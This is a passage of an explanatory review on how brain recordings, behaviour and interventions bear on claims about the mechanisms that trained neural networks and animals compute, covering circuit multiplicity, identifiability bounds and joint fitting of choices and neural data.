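# Using neural recordings alongside behaviour to test claims about what trained networks compute

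## What the comparison involves and what it is meant to test

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, and training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between them. Training produces a network that performs a task, but no description of how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe the mechanism, meaning the internal variables and causal steps by which the network turns inputs into outputs. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains, and researchers in the two fields now often compare a network's internal activity with recordings from a person or an animal, or fit one model to an animal's choices and neural signals at the same time. These comparisons are appealing partly because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. When several accounts of a network fit its behaviour, a brain recording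 might favour one of them, depending on what the recording measures and how the brain relates to the network.

Clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 3 makes 1, is a small example. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add whole numbers modulo 59, so that sums wrap round to 0 after 58. Two of their networks, with slightly different architectures, both learned to place the 59 numbers around circles, with the number *a* at the angle *wa* for some fixed step *w*, but they use these circles to compute the sum differently. The "Clock" network adds the angles of the two inputs, *a* and *b*, which requires it to multiply their coordinates. The "Pizza" network takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the circle's centre, so the network can find the answer from the thin slice of the circle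 containing the midpoint, without multiplying the inputs.

Both networks give every candidate answer *c* a score and choose the highest. For a single circle, the Clock score is cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The Pizza score is the same expression multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, the midpoint's distance from the centre. This factor does not depend on *c*, so unless it is zero, it does not change which answer ranks highest, and the networks can be distinguished by their scores but not by their answers. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

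A closer look at the outputs was informative in this case, but it isn't always. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small systems, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at the moment of response. Setting the input and reading the output at that moment cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials.

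Whether Clock and Pizza count as two mechanisms depends on the level of description. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which an information-processing system can be described, and *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might work in decimal digits with carrying, or in binary. At the implementation level, gears or silicon could carry out the steps. Clock and Pizza agree at the computational level but, as Zhong and colleagues describe them, use different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a more abstract description under which the two agree again. In both, each group of periodic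 units responds to a family of candidate answers that includes the correct one, and the overlap of these families identifies the correct answer. The claim that two networks compute differently, or that a network and a brain compute alike, is therefore true or false only relative to a level.

### What researchers can read from a network and from a brain

The data from an artificial network are its activations, the numbers its units output for a given input. In a feed-forward network, activations pass from input to output once. A recurrent network (RNN) also feeds its previous state back in at each step, so it can keep track of time or past events. Networks can use that state in different ways. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes two that learned to reproduce a time interval. One followed the same path of internal states while measuring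 the interval and while reproducing it, and the other moved to a new region of states to reproduce it. Language models learn to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Most are transformers, in which components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. In all these networks, a researcher can read every activation, rerun the same input and overwrite any unit's activation. Nobody can do this with a whole brain, and each recording method captures only part of its activity.

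Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and fine probes can detect the spikes of individual cells. The Neuropixels probe has about 1,000 recording sites along one centimetre and times spikes to the millisecond, according to *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (2017). It misses activity away from the probe. The dataset in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) covers 279 brain areas, but it took 139 mice. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* (2025) used 20 sessions and eight areas from this dataset, with only three to seven areas recorded together in each session. A picture of the whole brain at this resolution therefore combines recordings from different animals.

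Fibre photometry can track a particular chemical but cannot distinguish single cells. Researchers implant an optical fibre 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres thick and collect light from a sensor protein that fluoresces in the presence of a chemical such as dopamine. *Building bridges* explains that the fibre records a bulk signal from all the fluorescent cells near its tip. This signal follows events over fractions of a second to seconds. *Fluorescence detection of dopamine signaling to the primate striatum* (2025) reports that in the monkey striatum, a region deep in the brain, the dopamine signal rose when a reward came unexpectedly and fell when an expected reward did not come. Many models of learning contain a variable that behaves this way, the reward prediction error (reward received minus reward expected), so it is natural to test them against dopamine recordings. But one fibre yields only one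 number per moment, and any model with an error-like variable might match it.

Functional MRI (fMRI) covers the whole human brain without surgery, in small blocks of tissue called voxels, but it measures blood oxygenation rather than the activity of neurons. Normally, when neurons work harder, blood flow rises by more than oxygen use does, so the blood carries more oxygen and the signal goes up. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured flow and oxygen use separately in 40 people. In about 40% of the voxels with significant signal changes, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the signal. In voxels where the signal rose during a memory task and fell during mental arithmetic, oxygen use went up both times, so researchers can't correct the mismatch by always flipping the sign for certain voxels.

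Electrodes inside the human skull record neural activity electrically rather than through changes in the blood. Surgeons implant them on the surface of the cortex or deep within it to find the source of seizures in people with drug-resistant epilepsy. The electrodes record fast electrical fields that reflect large populations of neurons over several cubic millimetres, according to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2026), though added microwires can record single cells. Surgeons place the electrodes according to clinical need, so coverage varies from patient to patient.

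### Three inferences

Studies that combine networks and recordings draw three kinds of conclusion, sometimes in the same paper. Some draw conclusions about the brain from a network, some about an animal's mechanism from a model fitted to that animal's data, and some about a trained network from brain recordings. Evidence that supports one kind of conclusion can provide no support for another.

Reasoning from a network to the brain means treating the network as a hypothesis about neural computation. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023) defends this use of networks. Building a network involves choosing an architecture, a training task and a learning rule, and recordings can contradict predictions that follow from those choices. The paper also stresses an old point from the philosophy of science, that no hypothesis can be tested alone. Each prediction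 also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as how units map onto voxels, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, reconstruct an argument they find throughout the field: if a model correlates with human brain data or behaviour, it does what humans do; this model correlates; therefore it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but its first premise is false, because very different mechanisms can produce the same mapping from inputs to outputs. Guest and Martin add that researchers do not apply the premise when it would count against a model. Networks can misclassify images after changes too small for people to see, yet few researchers conclude from this that the networks never correlated with human data.

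It is more defensible to assume the converse, that a model should correlate with brains if it does what they do. A poor match then counts against a network, provided the auxiliary assumptions hold, but a good match doesn't distinguish it from the other networks, possibly many, that match equally well. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites earlier findings that vision models differing in many respects reach similar scores.

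Even a model trained on an animal's own choices or neural activity may exploit representations or computations other than the ones that generated those data, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, gives a medical parallel. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches, so an algorithm might use headaches to predict that the symptoms have eased. The prediction fails if the patient takes a painkiller, because the headaches never caused the relief. A fitted model can rely on similar correlates and still predict held-out data very well, as long as those data come from the same conditions. Such a model remains useful as a source of hypotheses, and *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) makes that case even for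 models whose mechanisms turn out to differ from the brain's.

Using brain recordings to test a claim about a trained network requires an extra assumption, because the recordings measure the brain and not the network, whose activations can be inspected directly. Suppose two interpretability accounts of a language model disagree about which features it uses, and the features in one account predict fMRI responses better. This favours that account only if features that resemble brain activity are more likely to be ones the network uses. That bridging assumption has two parts. The network and the brain must have arrived at similar solutions at the level of description in question, and the measure of resemblance must pick up the parts of the network that contribute to its computation, not parts that merely respond to the same inputs. When researchers fit a model to behaviour and neural activity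 together, they do not need this assumption, because the recordings helped to set the model's parameters, but they learn about that model and not about another network trained on the task alone.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) offers evidence that trained networks and brains arrive at similar solutions. It compares more than 600 language and vision models with human brain activity and finds that better-performing models resemble the brain more, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. During training, resemblance rose before performance did. The paper interprets these results as convergent evolution. However, they concern whole models, so they do not show that the brain-like parts of a given model are the ones that matter for its performance. A better model may simply carry more information of every kind, including whatever the recordings reflect.

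Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested that directly. People and 17 language models completed patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The researchers scored each attention head on how closely its responses to eight pattern types resembled human EEG (voltages recorded from the scalp), and separately on how much its output contributed to the correct answer. The two scores were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.017. They then switched heads off in order of each score. Removing the top 12.5% by contribution lowered accuracy by about 43 percentage points more than removing random heads did. Removing the most brain-like heads lowered it by at most about 13 points more than random removal, and only after a quarter of all heads were gone.

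That is still some damage, and brain-like heads mattered more than random ones in 15 of the 17 models. The EEG target was also coarse. Its eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare, and the signals were averaged over participants, so a more precise recording might select better heads. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that brain resemblance can identify the parts of a network that its answers depend on.

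A single study can also draw inferences about both the brain and the model. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) studies the brain by using features from inside a language model to interpret the fMRI responses of eight people listening to 200 sentences. It also finds that the features that best predict these responses tend to be those that capture the most general information in the model's representations. This second result is about what the model's features capture, and it does not establish whether the model relies on them to predict words.

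### From information that is present to an organised mechanism

Hu and colleagues separate claims about what a network computes by the evidence each one needs. In order, the claims are that information is present in a component, that the system uses the information, that the component plays a stated role, and that the roles are organised in a stated way. Hu and colleagues do not ask researchers to test these claims in a fixed sequence, and expect them to revisit earlier questions in light of later findings.

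Presence is the easiest to establish. If a simple classifier can recover a variable from a set of activations or spikes, the information is there. Comparisons between networks and brains mostly test for presence, since they match what the two systems represent. Showing that a system uses the information takes further evidence, as the Pizza network illustrates. Its internal representation of the numbers contains three main circles, which it uses to compute its answers, and three extra ones. An observer could decode the numbers from the extra circles, and on their own they yield the right sum 16.7% of the time, about ten times the rate of guessing. Yet Zhong and colleagues found that the extra circles play no significant part in the network's final answers, and that the main circles alone give the right answer 99.7% of the time. They conjecture that the extra circles formed early in training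 to cover pairs of numbers on which the main circles fail, and that later training removed their influence on the answers but left the circles in the representation.

To show that a system uses information, researchers remove or change that information and look for an effect downstream. In a brain, the absence of an effect is hard to interpret. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of monkeys track accumulating evidence during decisions, yet *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* cites work in which silencing them left judgements of motion intact. But *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* (2022) reports impairments that other processes make up for, so an experimenter who tests too late may see no effect and wrongly conclude that the animal can do without the information.

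When an intervention has an effect, it shows that a component matters but not what the component does. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupted song immediately, while permanently destroying it caused deficits from which the birds recovered. The sudden silencing had upset circuits downstream, so the immediate effect overstated the region's own role in singing. In language models, removing an attention head can understate its importance, because later components can partly compensate for the loss. To establish a component's role, researchers have to state the operation they think it performs and predict which downstream quantities will change, when they will change, and which will stay the same.

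For organisation, Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on mice preparing a movement. Neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain hold the plan during a delay. When one side was briefly silenced, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When both sides were silenced, activity did not recover by the end of the delay. Both results were needed to determine how the two sides depend on each other. They suggested that the sides are partly redundant modules, each able to hold the plan and restore it in the other.

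## Why behaviour leaves the mechanism open, and what a recording can add

Suppose an animal repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms, each of which sometimes gives a reward worth 1. A common model of this behaviour stores a value for each arm, an estimate of its expected reward, and turns the values into choices with a softmax rule. The probability of choosing arm 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−β(*Q*₁ − *Q*₂))), where *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the stored values and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the animal favours the arm with the higher value.

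Suppose β is 5 and one candidate learner has stored values of 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, while another has 0.3 and 0.1. The rule uses only the difference between the values, which is 0.2 for both, so both learners choose arm 1 with probability 0.731. While the values stay fixed, no number of choices is enough to tell the learners apart, even though the first learner's value for arm 1 is twice the second's.

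The learners do differ in their reward prediction errors. When a choice of arm 1 brings a reward, the error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the first learner and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the second. Suppose that a dopamine signal, like those researchers record in mice, reports this error with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.6. The noise is twice the difference between the errors, so a single trial is weak evidence, but evidence accumulates over trials. The usual measure is the log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the recorded signal is under one learner than under the other, in units called nats. It grows on average by the squared difference between the errors divided by twice the noise variance, which is 0.3²/(2 × 0.6²) = 0.125 nats per trial. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires log 20, or about 3 nats, which takes about 24 trials. Doubling the noise would quadruple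 the number of trials needed.

This calculation assumes that the experimenter knows how the error maps onto the signal. Researchers often have to fit the readout, and they may let it add a constant to the error, which removes the difference between the learners. With an offset of 0.3, the first learner's predicted signal after a rewarded choice is also 0.7. The same offset works after an unrewarded choice, when the errors are −0.6 and −0.3, and after either outcome on arm 2. The expected evidence per trial therefore falls from 0.125 nats to zero. If the readout can multiply the error but not shift it, less evidence is lost. Matching the learners would take a factor of 1.75 after a reward and 0.5 after no reward, so a mixture of outcomes would still separate them.

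All of this describes a single moment, but real learners change. In the standard learning rule, the value of the chosen arm moves by a fixed fraction of the error. If that fraction is 0.1, one rewarded choice of arm 1 raises its value from 0.6 to 0.64 in the first learner and from 0.3 to 0.37 in the second. The probabilities of choosing arm 1 are now 0.769 and 0.794, so we can begin to tell the learners apart from their later choices. The difference between their errors has also shrunk from 0.3 to 0.27, so a constant offset can no longer account for it. How much this helps depends on which other parameters can vary, since a different learning rate or starting point might restore the match.

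### What it costs to establish a claim about a mechanism

Cognitive scientists took up brain imaging partly because many explanations fit the same behaviour, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out. He and colleagues, who constructed the feedback network and the chain with identical output probabilities, give a general theory of how much a measurement adds. In their theory, a claim attributes some property to a mechanism, such as "the stored value of arm 1 is above 0.45". An experiment consists of actions, each of which prepares the system in some state and records chosen variables. To establish the claim, the experimenter has to rule out every mechanism that lacks the property, including the one whose data would look most like the data from the true mechanism. The information distance D* measures how far away that rival is:

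D* = max over *w* of min over *θ′* of Σ *w*(*a*) · KL(*P*(*a*) ‖ *P′*(*a*))

Here *θ′* ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false, and *w*(*a*) is the share of trials spent on action *a*. *P*(*a*) and *P′*(*a*) are the outcome probabilities for that action under the true mechanism and the rival. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-likelihood ratio per trial when the true mechanism generates the data, which was 0.125 in the example. Taking the minimum gives the rival that is hardest to exclude, and taking the maximum gives the mix of actions that best excludes it.

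With only the two learners as candidates, D* is zero for choices alone and 0.125 for rewarded choices of arm 1 when the dopamine signal is added. D* becomes smaller if more candidates are allowed. Suppose the learner may store any pair of values, and the claim is that the value of arm 1 is above 0.45. The nearest rival now has values of 0.45 and 0.25. It makes the same choices as the true learner, and its errors differ from the true learner's by only 0.15, so D* falls to about 0.031 and the number of trials needed rises from 24 to 96.

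He and colleagues prove that these distances determine what an experiment can establish. Let α be the largest acceptable probability of asserting a false claim. If D* is zero, no procedure that keeps to this limit can assert the claim with probability above α, however much data it uses. If D* is positive, any such procedure that is certain to eventually assert the claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. For α = 0.05 the numerator is log 20, so the bound for the two learners is again 24 trials. As α approaches zero, a procedure that learns the best mix of actions as it goes can attain the bound. At ordinary error levels, the number of trials needed is usually several times the bound.

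The feedback network and the chain have a D* of exactly zero for behaviour. The feedback network has four on/off units. Each should switch on if an odd number of the other three are active, and it gets this right 78% to 85% of the time, depending on the unit. In the chain, each unit after the first copies the one before it correctly about 70% of the time. In both systems, the input is the state of the first unit, and the output is the state of one unit two steps later. In the feedback network, the starting state of every unit except the first reaches the output by two routes that cancel, so the output depends only on the first unit and noise. The output equals the input with probability 0.578 in both systems.

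Recording an interior unit at the intermediate step distinguishes the two networks, because the unit depends on three other units in the feedback network and on only one in the chain. About 17 trials with this unit are therefore enough for odds of 20 to 1, even with a sensor that misreads 10% of trials. Recording all four units reduces the number to about four. As with the two learners, the two networks behave the same at only one moment, so reading the output one step earlier or later would separate them without any internal recording. But He and colleagues also show that for any delay an experimenter picks, every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward counterpart that matches it at that delay, built with a separate layer of units for each time step.

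He and colleagues wanted to measure integrated information, written φ, in these systems. It is the amount of a system's power to constrain its own past and next states that would be lost if the system were cut apart in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the feedback network and zero for the chain. One theory controversially identifies φ with consciousness, but He and colleagues use it because behaviour does not determine it and they can compute it exactly in small networks.

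A recording does not help if it misses the part of the network that matters. He and colleagues recorded three of the four feedback units after a single step, and the unrecorded unit's reliability had no effect on the data. Networks with values of φ anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits produced identical recordings. Any valid 95% interval for φ must then be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, which is 84% of the largest value possible in a four-unit system, and more trials do not narrow it. Recording the same three units one step later does help, because the unrecorded unit has affected them by then.

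With two hidden units, even longer recordings can fail to determine each hidden unit's fidelity, which is 0 for a unit whose output doesn't depend on its inputs and 1 for a perfect one. In networks where every unit receives input from all the others, the recorded units depend on the two hidden ones only through the product of their fidelities. Hidden fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 therefore produce the same traces as 0.50 and 0.64. Setting one hidden unit to a chosen state once per trial distinguishes these cases. Most brain recordings miss nearly all the neurons involved in a task, so similar ambiguities are a serious possibility there, although real neurons are unlikely to have such an exact symmetry.

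A good fit to the recordings doesn't guarantee the correct φ either. He and colleagues fitted surrogate networks of the correct form to 262,144 observed transitions between states. The surrogates' predictions were off by less than 0.00004 nats per transition, yet φ was off by more than 20% in 1% of the fits. This can happen because φ jumps at certain boundaries in the space of mechanisms, so a surrogate with a tiny error in its parameters can fall on the wrong side of a boundary and still predict almost perfectly.

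### Circuits in networks that perform equally well

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually claim that a small set of components, often called a circuit, carries some variable. They test this with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the donor, and store the activations of the chosen components. They then run it on another input, the base, and replace those components' activations with the stored ones. If the components carry the variable, the output should change to what the donor's value of the variable implies.

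Swapping in a component's activations from another input tests whether the component carries information specific to the input, which deleting it does not test. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so although the model depended on these neurons, there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

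He and colleagues used interchange interventions on 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, trained to report whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence is odd. Suppose the base sequence begins 110 and the donor sequence begins 100. After a network had read each beginning separately, the experimenters copied the activations of some units from the donor run into the base run, which then continued with, say, 010. The full base sequence contains three 1s and the full donor sequence two, so if the copied units carry the running parity, the network should answer "even" rather than "odd". The experimenters tried every subset of units on all 512 combinations of beginnings and continuations, and defined the circuit size as the number of units in the smallest subset that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

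All 30 networks solved the task perfectly, but their circuits differed in size. Ten networks had circuits of two units, nineteen had circuits of three, and one had a circuit of four. Recurrent networks trained on richer tasks also form families of different solutions, but here the search for circuits was exhaustive, so the differences in size cannot be due to missed circuits.

It is less clear how fundamental the differences are. Circuit size depends on a threshold, so two nearly identical networks whose best pairs of units succeed 89% and 91% of the time will be assigned different sizes. In ten of the networks, the size changed during training while accuracy stayed the same. A network that spreads parity over three units may also follow the same algorithm as one that keeps it in two. The experiment shows that equally accurate networks can hold a variable in different places, which in Marr's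 terms is a difference of implementation.

The same happens in language models. He et al. gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, sentences that name two people, repeat one name as the giver of something, and stop before naming the recipient. The right answer is the name that has appeared only once. At the 90% threshold, the model needs three attention heads. Five models with the same architecture, all trained with one recipe but different random seeds, need two each. At the 95% threshold, some of those five need two and others need three. All six models are at least 98.9% accurate.

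An exhaustive search is infeasible for larger models, so He and colleagues ran audits instead. They searched seven models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks, for small sets of heads that seemed sufficient. Before each audit they wrote down a claim of the form "at most *k* heads suffice at this threshold" and predicted how many interventions it would take to establish. They then tested the claim on fresh prompts. The procedure established 220 of the 223 audited claims, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and the number fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of them. The three failures all concerned a threshold of 98% in the smallest model, where the best sets succeeded 98.0% to 98.1% of the time. Such claims are hard to establish according to the theory, because the number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the distance to the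 threshold.

A less careful method is to estimate every candidate's success rate on 100 prompts and check whether any clears the threshold. When He et al. did this, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

Showing that a small circuit exists takes much less computation than showing that no smaller one does, because the first claim needs only one example and the second requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing all pairs of heads in a model took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. Where both claims succeeded, they established the exact size of the smallest circuit. Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries almost perfectly, but this circuit had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in both the smaller and the larger one. These results establish how many heads are enough, but not what the heads compute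 or whether another set of the same size would also pass the test.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, enumerated rival explanations of very small networks. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute XOR in many ways. For example, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, a NAND gate outputs 1 unless both are, and an AND gate combines the two results. An explanation of the network has to specify both the gates and the units that implement them.

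Méloux and colleagues followed two common strategies. In the first, a researcher looks for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, then interprets its units. The network contained 85 such parts that computed XOR perfectly. Each had about 536 consistent assignments of gates to units on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. In the second strategy, the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for units whose states match its intermediate steps. The test is interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 assignments with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

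Some of the differences included in the count are fairly small. Méloux and colleagues describe another XOR network in detail, and two of the four algorithms that passed there use the same units. Where one has OR, the other has its negation, and the same goes for AND, so a reader might call them one explanation with the labels reversed. But in each of these algorithms, either of two units can serve as OR (or its negation), and the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

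As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had only one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because less of the network was left unused, but only up to four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve this, because several were often equally simple.

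Yavuz found something similar to the results from toy logic-gate networks in language models with about one to two billion parameters. The questions required two facts in sequence. To reach the answer "Scar", for example, a model first had to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the simpler question "who is the main character?" usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. These counts are based on the model's preference between the first word fragments of the two answers. Yavuz did not check the separate subsets by letting the model write out its answer.

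*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of rival explanations, underspecification and overdetermination. In underspecification, the data are too poor to choose between explanations. The two learners with the same choices are an example, and a better recording can separate them. In overdetermination, the network contains several pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. Yavuz's separate subsets appear to be an example. More data would then confirm that all the pathways exist, and an accurate account would include them all. Richer interventions can reveal how the pathways relate, but no recording should be expected to identify one of them as the mechanism.

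Different circuits may also be different samples of one mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, automatically searched for circuits in five language models on a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other text, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They varied how common the words were and repeated each search, which gave 75 circuits. On average, two circuits from the same model shared 37% to 80% of their combined connections, depending on the model. Judged by their structure, some connections seemed to specialise in rare words and others in common ones.

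When Makou and colleagues tested the connections, the specialisation disappeared. Connections that the search had found for only one kind of word helped with the other kinds 81% to 97% as much. In the four larger models, a core that most conditions shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In six small networks that Makou and colleagues had trained to use two separate rules, the same procedure found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure, which shows that it can detect a real difference. But *Explanation Multiplicity (2026)* reports a direct measurement of its own alternative circuits and finds that they are not interchangeable in function, so whether two circuits amount to one mechanism has to be tested in each case.

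Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that explanations need not be unique to be useful. An engineer who wants to predict or change a network's answers can use any explanation that supports the right predictions and interventions. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. The reply is good as long as the explanation is used within the range of conditions in which it was tested. Two explanations that agree on every test so far can give different predictions for new inputs or interventions, and a user who knows only one of them will not see the risk. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the practical view favourably, but recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, rather than whichever one their method returned.

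Someone who thinks that a network implements one particular algorithm, and wants to know which, needs evidence that the candidate algorithms predict differently, not just a useful explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that asking fewer questions of a network can never reduce the number of explanations that answer all of them perfectly, so singling out one explanation requires richer questions or a shorter list of candidates. Other knowledge may justify a shorter list, but the list is then an assumption rather than a finding.

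### When the recording comes from another system

In the theory of He and colleagues, the recordings come from the system the claim is about. A dopamine signal from a mouse meets this condition when the claim is about the mouse. The experimenter still has to worry about the readout and what the fibre doesn't record, but two accounts of the mouse's learning can predict different signals, so D* can be positive.

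When the claim is about a trained network, a brain recording does not meet the condition. Nothing in the network affects the brain, so without the bridging assumption that the two have arrived at similar solutions, the brain data are equally probable under every account of the network, and D* is zero. The assumption can connect the brain data to the network, but it also limits how strong the evidence can be.

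How much brain recordings can show about a network is limited by how often networks share the brain's solution. Suppose that, before any recordings, a network is equally likely to use variable X or variable Y, and that recordings then show beyond doubt that the brain uses X. If networks trained on this task share the brain's solution 80% of the time, the odds that this network uses X are 4 to 1, and longer or cleaner brain recordings cannot raise them. For the odds to reach 20 to 1, networks would have to share the brain's solution more than 95% of the time, and only studies of networks can show whether they do. Direct interventions on the network are not limited in this way, and in the audits by He and colleagues, a few hundred or a few thousand interventions were often sufficient.

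## Fitting one model to choices and neural signals together

Recordings from an animal's own brain bear directly on the animal's mechanism, but researchers have mostly used behaviour and recordings one after the other. In model-based fMRI, they fit a model to people's choices, calculate its internal variables on every trial, and then search the brain for voxels whose signals follow those variables. Wunderlich, Rangel and O'Doherty did this in 2009 with people who chose between an eye movement and a button press while the chance of a reward for each action drifted. They fitted a learner with one stored value per action and a softmax choice rule. Activity in part of the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, followed the value of the button press but not that of the eye movement. A nearby area involved in eye movements showed the reverse pattern.

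This procedure fits the model to the choices alone. If two models predict the choices equally well, the researcher searches the brain for the variables of whichever one the fit returned, without using the recordings to decide between them. Dezfouli, Morris and colleagues (2018) point out in *Integrated accounts of behavioral and neuroimaging data using flexible recurrent neural network models* that when the brain tracks different variables from the model's, either the search misses the relevant signals or the researcher has to alter the model by hand to try to make its variables look more like brain activity. They instead trained one recurrent network on the choices and the fMRI data at the same time.

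### The joint objective

A jointly fitted model has an internal state *h*, which it updates as events occur, and two readouts. One turns *h* into a probability for each possible choice, and the other turns the same *h* into a predicted neural signal. Fitting the model means finding the parameters Θ that minimise

L(Θ) = L_choice(Θ) + λ · L_neural(Θ)

L_choice is the sum of −log π(*a*) over trials, where π(*a*) is the probability the model gave to the subject's actual choice. L_neural is the sum of squared differences between the predicted and recorded signals, and λ sets its weight. Because Θ includes the rule for updating the state as well as the readouts, errors in predicting either the choices or the signals can change how the state evolves.

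The two learners whose values for arm 1 were 0.6 and 0.3 have identical choice probabilities, so their choice losses are equal and only the neural term can separate them. If the first learner is the true one and the dopamine noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, the expected squared error on a rewarded choice of arm 1 is 0.36 for the first learner and 0.36 + 0.3² = 0.45 for the second. Any positive λ therefore favours the true learner. The size of λ matters when the choices and the neural signals favour different learners. Suppose the second learner's value for arm 2 is slightly different, and it now fits the choices better by 0.01 nats per trial because the animal does not follow the softmax rule exactly. The first learner then has the lower joint loss only if 0.09λ is more than 0.01, so λ must be above about 0.11.

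If the neural noise is Gaussian and independent across measurements, minimising the joint loss gives the maximum-likelihood fit when λ is 1 divided by twice the noise variance. In the example, λ is 1/(2 × 0.36), or about 1.39, and the neural term contributes 1.39 × 0.09 = 0.125 nats per trial, as in the earlier calculation. Noise in real recordings is usually correlated between neighbouring voxels and successive moments, so using this value of λ counts the same information several times.

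Researchers can then test the fitted model on held-out data of each kind, but they should not expect both scores to improve. When two mechanisms predict the same choices, picking the right one cannot raise the score on held-out choices from the same task. It should instead improve predictions of held-out recordings, or of choices under new conditions where the mechanisms make different predictions. Researchers can compare the jointly fitted model with one fitted to choices alone, whose parameters they freeze before fitting a neural readout. If the jointly fitted model predicts new recordings better and choices no worse, the recordings used in fitting have improved the model's internal variables and not only its readout.

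The two readouts can share a state without using the same variables. For example, if the state has four units, two could feed the choice readout and two the neural readout, with no interaction between the pairs. The joint loss is then the sum of two unrelated losses. Each pair can minimise its own loss whatever the value of λ, so the recordings have no influence on how the model explains the choices. Zdeblick (2023), in *Using Machine Learning to Identify Functional Properties of Complex Systems*, analysed this problem in linear networks that predict neural activity and also perform a task. The training problem splits into two separate ones unless the hidden layer is a bottleneck, too narrow to keep all the input features that the two outputs would use. Zdeblick found that nonlinearities, constraints on the parameters and limited training time modify this condition, so it does not apply exactly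 to the networks that researchers fit to real data. A large state is still a reason to check whether the two readouts depend on the same units.

### Choices and fMRI in one recurrent network

Dezfouli and colleagues used data that Wunderlich's team had collected from 22 people, who made about 300 choices each. Their network has 48 gated recurrent units, which learn how much of their old state to keep at each step. The inputs are the previous action, the previous reward and the current stage of the task. A softmax readout gives the probability of each action, and a weighted sum of the 48 units gives the predicted neural activity in each of 63,191 voxels. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so they applied a standard curve for that delay to each prediction before comparing it with the scan.

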